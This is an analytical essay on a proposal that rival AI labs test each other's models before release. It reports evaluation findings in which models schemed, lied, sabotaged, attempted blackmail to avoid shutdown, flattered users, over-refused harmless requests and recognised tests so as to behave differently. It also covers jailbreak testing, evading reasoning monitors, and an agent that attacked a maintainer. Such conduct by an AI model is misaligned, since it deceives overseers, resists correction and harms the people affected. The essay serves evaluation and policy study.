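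In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes the campaign. By September, Anthropic reported much larger totals. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
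| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of widespread copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

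Anthropic's numbers come from its own logs, and it matched accounts to companies using evidence such as internet addresses and details of the requests. It has published only a small part of that evidence. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a response to the June accusation by Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that does not rebut the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

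The most relevant case for Musk's plan involves his own company, xAI, now SpaceXAI. On 30 April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, in a federal court in California. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first said that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt asked whether that meant yes, Musk answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. He added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate your own.

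Musk did not say how much xAI had copied or from which models, so his testimony doesn't show that copying OpenAI contributed much to Grok. But it does confirm one case of the copying that people in the industry had long assumed went on between American labs, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* points out. OpenAI has a good reason to refuse SpaceXAI anything beyond ordinary queries. Musk could fairly reply that if everyone already copies released models, one more week of ordinary access changes little.

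### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of early users

When a model is dangerous, misuse is a bigger concern than copying. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. The flaws it found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the programme, lists 11 outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic vetted these users and gave them access with reduced safeguards. According to a summary of the model's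 system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, classifiers monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026).

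Glasswing is a partial precedent for Musk's plan. Through it, Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI models of their own, access to a model that the public could not use. But these competitors were using it to check their own software, and Anthropic had not asked them to look for reasons to delay the model's release. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI were not among the named launch partners.

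Despite the careful selection, a small group in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they apparently did not use it for attacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*).

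David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. The intruders came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so the case is not evidence that partners leak. But it shows how much security depends on the least careful contractor, and under Musk's plan every competing lab would bring its own contractors.

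### Other costs of early access

Early access also helps competitors plan. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A competitor with a week's notice could bring forward its own launch, cut its prices or prepare an unflattering comparison. These are ordinary business risks, and a lab might accept them in exchange for the same access to its rivals' models.

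Governments can restrict who takes part in this testing. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). While such an order is in force, a lab can't let a rival's red team test the model if the team includes foreign citizens, and AI companies hire from all over the world.

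Small labs would have particular trouble, because a start-up may have good researchers but no secure rooms, no round-the-clock security staff and little experience of vetting employees. Strict security requirements from the large labs would shut it out, but loose ones would make its office an obvious place to steal a rival's model.

### Possible protections

A neutral body could run a secure test site where competitors query the model but can't remove the transcripts. This would help small labs most, since they would not need their own facilities. The site would also make it safer to show testers the model's full reasoning or remove its safeguards. The testers would lose time learning an unfamiliar system, which matters when they have only a week. Many red teams also use AI models to generate attacks, and they would have to bring those models to the site, where the host could study them.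 The host would need to be very secure, because it would hold one unreleased model after another.

Labs could separate their testers from the staff who build models, and bar the testers from product work for some months after each test. This would limit how much testers could leak from memory, which no computer system can control. But many of the best testers are model builders, and a small lab may not be able to spare them. Strict separation would also stop testers from using what they learned to make their own company's models safer.

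Contracts could forbid training on the outputs and require testers to delete them. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but the campaigns of 2026 happened anyway. A contract should work better against a named American company that can be sued than against an anonymous account in a proxy network. Proving a violation would still be hard, because a few thousand copied answers would be a tiny part of a frontier model's training data. The restrictions would also deprive the tester of some useful safety data, since labs use examples of successful jailbreaks to train their own models to resist them.

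A cap on queries is the easiest protection to enforce, but it makes rare faults harder to find. If a fault appears in a fraction p of similar queries, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a cap of 10,000 queries, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100,000 queries. They would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance, twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Skilled testers do better because they target likely weak points, but they would still miss some faults under a cap low enough to hinder copying.

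The developer could set a different cap on questions for each subject. Copiers mostly want a model's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools, so the developer could allow far more questions about weapons than about programming. This would work well for Musk's bomb example but less well for hacking, because testing for dangerous hacking ability also tests programming skill.

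## What competitors find when they test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the closest precedent for Musk's plan. Each found faults in the other's products, and some OpenAI models helped testers plan terrorist attacks after little more than a direct request. But all the models were already on sale, so no release depended on the results, and both companies have replaced them several times since. A week of testing before release could catch faults as common as these but would probably miss rare ones. It could also miss common faults if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

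### How the 2025 exercise worked

The two companies ran the tests in June and July and published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models could answer with or without this step.

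OpenAI used Claude through its public API, which lets developers connect their own software to the model. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. The models still had their training to refuse harmful requests, so the tests mostly measured how well that training held up.

Both labs used tests they already had. This saved a lot of work but made some comparisons unfair, because each lab had designed its tests around its own models, which it knew much better. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from the scores.

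### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI's first group of tests checked whether models put the developer's rules above a user's conflicting requests. In one test, users try to trick the model into revealing a secret password. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. On a harder version, the Claude models did as well as OpenAI's reasoning models or slightly better. In one failure, Opus 4 recognised the trick and explained that it would not fall for it, but quoted the password in the explanation.

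Claude also did best when users tried to talk a model out of its developer's rules over several messages. OpenAI replayed these conversations word for word from earlier red-teaming, which it said had targeted its own models. Claude's good scores therefore partly reflect that it had different weaknesses, some of which red-teamers would probably have found if they had started afresh on Claude.

The second group covered jailbreaks. OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, for roughly 1,200 prompts per model. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. However, another AI system had graded the answers, and after reading many of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that bad grading caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked for help in turning away certain tenants without admitting why. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for a blunt refusal but failed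 Opus 4 for giving lawful advice on screening tenants. Even allowing for such mistakes, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak.

In another jailbreak test, the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin, which surprised OpenAI. When OpenAI used the separate developer message that its own models accept, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left this message out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. A competitor trying to be fair can therefore end up testing a model in a weaker setup than the one customers use.

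The third group measured hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In some tests, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more things up. On short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. The companies had mostly made different choices about when a model should decline to answer, and neither is clearly a fault. OpenAI had also switched off web search, which makes the questions almost trivial.

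The fourth group tested for scheming, which here covers lying, deliberately doing badly on a test, and reaching a goal by means the user would not want. OpenAI and Apollo Research had designed 13 scenarios that put an AI agent under pressure to misbehave. In one, the agent gets an impossible programming task, and the testers check whether it claims to have completed it. In another, the agent's research funding depends on a score staying low, and the testers check whether it plants bugs to keep the score low.

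OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least on average, while Opus 4 with reasoning on and o4-mini schemed noticeably more. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports an average scheming rate below 25% for every model. The scenarios were built to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. The two companies' models performed almost the same overall, but their written reasoning differed. When o3 was going to lie, it usually wrote that plan in its reasoning. Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even while misleading, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have more trouble catching it.

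### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on open-ended exploration. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report, agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models in unusual settings. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Anthropic's researchers also hand-built fictional scenarios in which a model could do something harmful, such as leak documents or deny someone medical care.

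The most serious findings concerned misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with simulated requests about making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Claude and o3 resisted such requests more often, as eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* also reports. This is close to Musk's example of a lab reporting that it had made a bomb with a competitor's AI. But Anthropic had often given the models permissive instructions, and some of the safeguards around them were off, so an ordinary ChatGPT user might not have got the same answers.

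All the models sometimes told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy). In the worst cases, they endorsed the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. They usually pushed back at first and then gave in, so a test that stopped after one or two messages would have recorded only the pushback.

Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong enough motive. Every model also sometimes reported its employer's crimes to outsiders when told to act boldly, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others. The Claude models succeeded most often in a test of covert sabotage. Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater general skill at agent tasks, and after it adjusted for that skill, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage.

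On most measures, Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4. The main complaint about o3 was that it refused harmless requests in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic said it was not acutely worried that any of the models would carry out serious sabotage or escape control, but it was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

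Anthropic used Claude for much of the summarising and scoring, which could have biased the results. Most of the tests presented tools and tasks to the models as plain text, against OpenAI's advice to developers, and this may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also needed a feature that OpenAI's API does not offer to outsiders. An OpenAI team testing the same models could have avoided the last two problems.

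### Whether the developers learned anything new

Musk's case for cross-lab checks depends on competitors finding things the developer has missed. According to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he told the *All-In* summit on 15 September 2026 that the developer is like an author who can no longer see the errors in a manuscript. He also worried about overfitting, where a company tunes its model to a fixed set of tests until it does well on them without being any safer. Competitors would use tests that the model had not been tuned to pass.

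The 2025 exercise supports this only in part. OpenAI said it had already seen the strength of its reasoning models in its own tests, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was working on. It said Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior" covered less familiar ground. A company has an obvious reason to say it already knew about a fault, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Anthropic found a serious danger OpenAI had overlooked.

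Musk's point about using different tests has better support. In the tutoring test, Sonnet 4 and o3 both resisted most of the prompts but failed on different kinds. A developer that had collected prompts by attacking only one model would have overestimated the safety of the other.

Publishing the results also let customers compare GPT-4.1 with Claude, though OpenAI may have known for months that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help with dangerous requests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies hoped businesses would use the results to choose between models. Musk's October proposal has a competitor report a fault to the developer but doesn't include publishing it, so customers could lose this benefit.

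### Attempts to repeat the exercise

The two companies wanted the pilot to lead to regular cooperation between labs, iAfrica reported at the time. Soon after the tests ended, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken the rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety tests, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access (MEXC).

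In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* relays that the draft would have given each company API access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones, and that both would have promised not to keep the other's data. Although the two companies had tested each other's models before, the agreement they were negotiating was much narrower than Musk's plan.

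Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. 华尔街见闻 reports in its headline that the companies are still in talks, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that they quietly dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan blames a problem that affects any voluntary safety agreement. That may be right, but a deal can also fail over ordinary contract terms. No published results from a second exchange have turned up.

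Labs can also test competitors' models without an agreement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on 14 models to see whether AI agents would act against the interests of the people they worked for. Eight of the models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Musk's xAI, and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot. The study was wider than the 2025 exercise and covered much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. But the competitors did not test Anthropic's models in return, and Anthropic can generally test only those competitors' models that are already available to customers. An agreement would mainly add earlier access and relaxed safeguards.

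### What testers can do in a week

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models over two months, using tests they had already written and models that were already public. Much of that work would fit into a week. OpenAI found its tests straightforward to run, and a computer can send 1,200 prompts and collect the answers in a few hours. Working out what the answers mean takes longer, as the trouble with the automatic grader showed. OpenAI thought shared tools and standard formats would make future rounds easier. Without them, each lab in Musk's scheme would have to adapt its tests to every new model.

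Rushed preparations can also be dangerous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (August 2026) reported that models under test in the UK had taken 19 actions to try to hack third parties. In related cases at Irregular, a company that tests AI models, the test environment had internet access to make the results realistic. A person familiar with those cases told Axios that the developers and testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected the tests to run differently. Competitors who see a new model for only a week would have little time to sort out such misunderstandings.

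Independent evaluators have run short of time too. METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, tested OpenAI's o1-preview before its release in 2024. In the time it had, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's ability to act autonomously, according to the Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness*. No figures have turned up for how long outside evaluators had with 2026 models, so it is hard to say how Musk's week compares with current practice.

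If testing starts earlier, the model may change after the test. Apollo Research found so much scheming and deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version that Apollo had not tested. Anthropic thought a test of that version would have had different results, but the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, criticised the company for relying on that belief. Musk's timetable avoids most of this problem, since a model one week from release should be nearly final, but it leaves the developer too little time to fix a problem as deep as the one Apollo found.

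Government testers have already had this kind of early access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 as part of what its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. An ongoing arrangement lets testers prepare their tools and agree on procedures before a new model arrives, so they can spend the week testing. Competitors could do the same if they took part in every release.

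### The chance of finding a rare fault

The same calculation as for a cap on queries applies here. If a fault appears on average once in N attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

When N is large, this is very close to 1 − e^(−n/N), so the chance of seeing the fault depends on the number of attempts, n, relative to the fault's rarity, N. If n equals N, testers have about a 63% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, they need about three times as many attempts as N.

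| Fault appears once in | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 3% |

The first column of results corresponds to the 100 runs that OpenAI gave each model in each scheming scenario. A model that behaves well in all 100 could still misbehave in up to about 3% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. The last column covers three competitors making 10,000 attempts each. Together they would very probably find the one-in-10,000 fault, but would have only a 3% chance of finding the one-in-a-million fault. If customers sent the model ten million similar requests a day, that fault would appear about ten times a day.

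Testers who send slight variations on the same prompt will do worse than these figures, because their attempts are not independent. Three labs with different tests should therefore learn more than a single lab running its own test three times as often, which also supports Musk's plan.

The testers also have to notice the fault when it appears. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, it will produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 attempts, while a one-in-10,000 fault would appear about once. Someone would have to check all the flagged answers to find the real fault, and the grader might not have flagged it.

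### Which faults suit outside testers

Competitors are well placed to find faults that show up often and in a single answer. These usually include weak safeguards and a willingness to help with weapons. A tester can ask thousands of questions in a day. When the model answers a request it should have refused, the tester can send the exact prompt and answer to the developer, who can try to reproduce the problem within minutes. In 2025, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were willing to help with attacks, and it didn't need many tries or much ingenuity to do so. Officials might still have to judge whether the instructions would work, but the developer would already know that its model had failed to refuse.

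A model's behavior over long tasks is harder to test in a week. If a task takes an AI agent eight hours, a tester running 100 copies day and night could finish 2,100 attempts in that week, which gives about a 19% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts. Each attempt also leaves a long record, and the harmful step may look normal until someone compares it with what happened hours earlier.

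Some of this conduct also depends on circumstances that a tester might not think of. Anthropic gives the example of MJ Rathbun, an agent running on software called OpenClaw, which offered code to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to change his mind. A tester could build a scenario like this now, but would have had to guess at it before it happened.

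Even with more time, testers might not know what to look for. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators more work while many questions remain about the science behind the tests. According to AISI, finding out whether a model would misuse its abilities when it has the opportunity is a much harder scientific problem than measuring the abilities themselves. A competitor can show that a model can write attack software by getting it to write some, but no similar demonstration would show that the model would never use that skill against its own developer.

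### Models that recognise tests

A test is only useful if the model behaves in it as it would in real use, and frontier models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In the 2025 scheming tests, OpenAI found passages where Opus 4 and o3 reasoned that they might be in a test. In one passage, o3 decided that a programming task was impossible and probably a trap, and concluded that it must not cheat. Its behavior would look the same whether it avoided cheating because cheating was wrong or because it thought someone was watching.

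This lowers the chance of detection calculated earlier. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts in real use, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will then see the fault only once in 100,000 attempts, and their chance of finding it in 10,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, no number of attempts will reveal the fault, and the testers will report that they found nothing. Similarly, Nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic would have reported much the same observations in the Claude Opus 4 system card if the model had been deceptive.

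In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. A model could do this by putting a small bug, easily mistaken for an honest error, into a system meant to oversee other models. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pre-release version of Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. They also examined how able and how inclined the models were to distinguish a test from real use.

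Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. If the reasoning shows that a model suspects a test, testers can set that run aside or redesign the scenario, but if they see only the answers, they have to guess whether it does. A model might recognise a test without writing that down, but reading the reasoning is still one of the few checks that outsiders can make within a week.

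Competitors' tests could be harder for a model to recognise than its developer's own, because the model is less likely to have encountered them in training. But they could also be easier to recognise if they differ from the way people normally use the model. Anthropic's scenarios in 2025 were artificial and used an unusual format for OpenAI's models. The developer could help competitors make their tests look more like everyday work by supplying typical instructions and examples of real tasks, with customers' private details removed.

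## Whether competitors would report faults honestly

A competitor would probably report a serious fault accurately if the developer could reproduce it, because an accurate report would already hurt the developer and a false one would soon be exposed. Competitors are less reliable when the seriousness of a fault is a matter of judgement, and labs that test each other repeatedly have a reason to be lenient. The American nuclear industry and Google's Project Zero have both sustained this kind of checking for years, but under conditions that Musk's plan mostly lacks.

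### What a tester gains from each choice

According to 李, Musk said at the *All-In* summit in September that AI companies should not grade their own homework, and that competitors should grade it and raise the alarm when they find a problem. This replaces the developer's bias in favour of its own model with a competitor's bias against that model.

A lab that has tested a competitor's model can report what it found, exaggerate it or keep quiet. An example with invented numbers shows when each choice is profitable. Suppose a week's delay costs the developer $30 million and earns the tester $20 million, because some customers buy from the tester instead of waiting. Suppose also that a tester caught exaggerating loses $100 million through lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

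If the tester finds a serious fault, it can earn $20 million at no risk by reporting it accurately. Staying silent earns it nothing at first. The tester could benefit later if the fault embarrasses the developer after release, but it would be gambling that the harm affects only its rival and that nobody learns it knew about the fault.

Exaggeration becomes tempting when the tester has found only a minor fault. An accurate report then causes no delay and earns nothing. If G is the gain from a rival's delay, p the chance of exposure and F the penalty, exaggeration pays when

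G > p × F

With these numbers, the tester breaks even at a 20% chance of exposure. On average, it would gain $10 million at 10% and lose $10 million at 30%. A tester about to launch a competing model might gain $60 million from the delay, so only a chance of exposure above 60% would deter it.

The chance that a false report will be exposed depends mostly on the kind of fault. A developer can rerun a reported jailbreak and disprove a false claim the same day, before the claim has delayed anything. A claim of deception during long tasks is much harder to disprove in a week. The tester may not have to lie, since it can pick the most alarming transcript out of hundreds or call a moderate problem severe.

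Musk also suggested making the labs' safety-testing tools open source. Developers could then rerun a competitor's tests, which would make exaggerating faults riskier. But they could also tune their models to pass those tests, which is the overfitting that Musk wants competitors to prevent.

Musk has not proposed any penalty for a false report, so the main deterrent would be the risk to the tester's reputation. The 2025 exercise is slightly reassuring, because OpenAI and Anthropic each reported some findings in the other's favour. However, no release depended on the results, so neither company had much to gain by exaggerating faults. Each also knew that the other was about to publish findings on its own models, which gave both a reason to soften their criticism.

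### How repeated checks could make labs lenient

Under Musk's plan, the same labs would test each other at every release, so a lab that wrote a harsh report could expect one in return. Suppose two labs each release a model in every round, and each model has one real fault that takes a week to fix. With the same invented numbers, the results of a round, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Lab B reports the fault | Lab B keeps quiet |
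|---|---|---|
| Lab A reports the fault | A loses 10, B loses 10 | A gains 20, B loses 30 |
| Lab A keeps quiet | A loses 30, B gains 20 | Neither gains or loses |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the public is worse off if the labs cooperate by staying silent. In a single round, each lab does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, a lab that reports first gains $20 million once and then loses $10 million in every later round, because the other lab starts reporting too. The losses cancel the gain after two more rounds and exceed it after a third. At the pace of July 2026, that would take about three months.

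In general, silence can last if G ≤ δ × D, where G is what a lab gains from its rival's delay and D is what the delayed lab loses. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a lab values the next round's money compared with this round's. Here δ has to be at least two thirds. Companies that release a model every month value next month's money almost as much as this month's, so the condition is easy to meet. Silence would break down if a lab gained more from the delay than its rival lost, or if it needed money urgently.

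An explicit deal between the labs to hide faults could break competition law, but they would not need one. Each lab could notice that its rivals write mild reports about it when it writes mild reports about them.

A third tester makes silence less attractive. Suppose a third lab finds and reports each fault half the time. The first two labs lose an average of $5 million a round even if they keep quiet about each other. That is still less than the $10 million they lose when both report everything, so adding a third tester isn't enough if nobody compares the reports. If somebody does, the quiet labs will have to explain why they missed what the third lab found. They do better by reporting once having to explain costs them more than $10 million each time. A third lab might also join the truce. An independent evaluator such as METR would have less reason to, because it has no model of its own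 to protect.

Published reports have a similar effect, because users who find a fault after release can check whether the testers mentioned it. Outsiders can also test alarming claims. But a bad report loses the developer more sales if customers can read it, so publication increases both the reward for exaggerating and the risk of being caught. Publication works best for faults that other people can reproduce.

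### How nuclear plants inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

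In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Rees describes a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the nuclear utilities' belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. Rees found that each utility had operated in isolation before the Three Mile Island accident.

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. The commission described inspection teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. INPO now adjusts the size of some teams to the plant's record, but it still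 visits about every two years. In a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO said it expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The grades grew out of a 1983 chief executives' workshop, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The inspectors give the grade to the utility's chief executive at the end of the visit.

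The oil spill commission also describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president read out every plant's grade to all the chief executives in a closed room. Anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO then congratulated the plants with a 1 at a larger dinner and did not mention the others. About 40% of plants had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4.

INPO does not publish the grades or the inspection reports. Its officials told Congress's auditors that, if the reports were public, they expected plant staff to speak less openly and utilities to become defensive and do only what the law required (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). INPO also expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage.

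This secrecy can leave the public unaware of safety problems. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices anyway.

### Why private reports still have consequences

INPO keeps its findings from the public but not from everyone who can put pressure on a nuclear plant. A badly run plant has to answer to the other chief executives, an insurer and, in serious cases, the government. Under Musk's October plan, only the developer is certain to hear about a fault.

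The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly. It reviews INPO's ratings and charges better-rated plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer would quickly discuss dropping the utility's coverage. INPO can also suspend a member, though by 2007 it had never needed to.

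If INPO finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the utility to report the violation. If the utility doesn't, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out. In 1990 the NRC began requiring its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations. The inspectors could not keep copies or use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action, which helped keep the plants willing to talk.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures work together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and kept sending inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in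 1988. The industry was willing to act against a member, but the process took more than three years and a government order.

### Whether the inspections made plants safer

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power. By 2007, according to INPO, most had no automatic shutdowns in a year and the median output was above 91%. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. By the end of 2024, median output was above 93%.

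The improvement is large, but it is hard to tell how much of it INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is evidence that INPO helped, though a model cannot fully replace a comparison group.

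INPO has also missed faults. In 2002, serious damage was found in the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, after more than two decades of INPO inspections across the industry. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

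Officials have disagreed about how much the inspections add. In 1991 NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that NRC inspectors already knew about any significant problems. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. Any successful peer review carries the risk that officials will cut back the oversight that helped make it work.

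### How AI labs differ from nuclear utilities

Like the utilities, the leading AI labs are few and have the expertise to check each other. But they gain much more from each other's troubles. A utility in Georgia can't win many customers from a badly run plant in Ohio. Some utilities now compete, but most of what they learn from an inspection has little commercial value. In the model above, G is close to zero for a utility and may be very large for an AI lab.

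Fixing faults also pays better in the nuclear industry than in AI. Jeff Place, an executive at INPO, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant that prevents shutdowns is safer and earns more. An AI lab that delays a model by a week to make it safer loses that week's sales, though it may avoid a more expensive failure later.

The utilities would also share the cost of a disaster. Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, argues that they founded INPO because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had in effect made them insure each other. Musk's plan includes no such arrangement. A catastrophe involving AI could lead governments to restrict every lab, which gives all the labs a reason to report a model that helps people build nuclear weapons. A smaller scandal could send the developer's customers to its competitors, so the labs share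 much less of the risk from ordinary faults.

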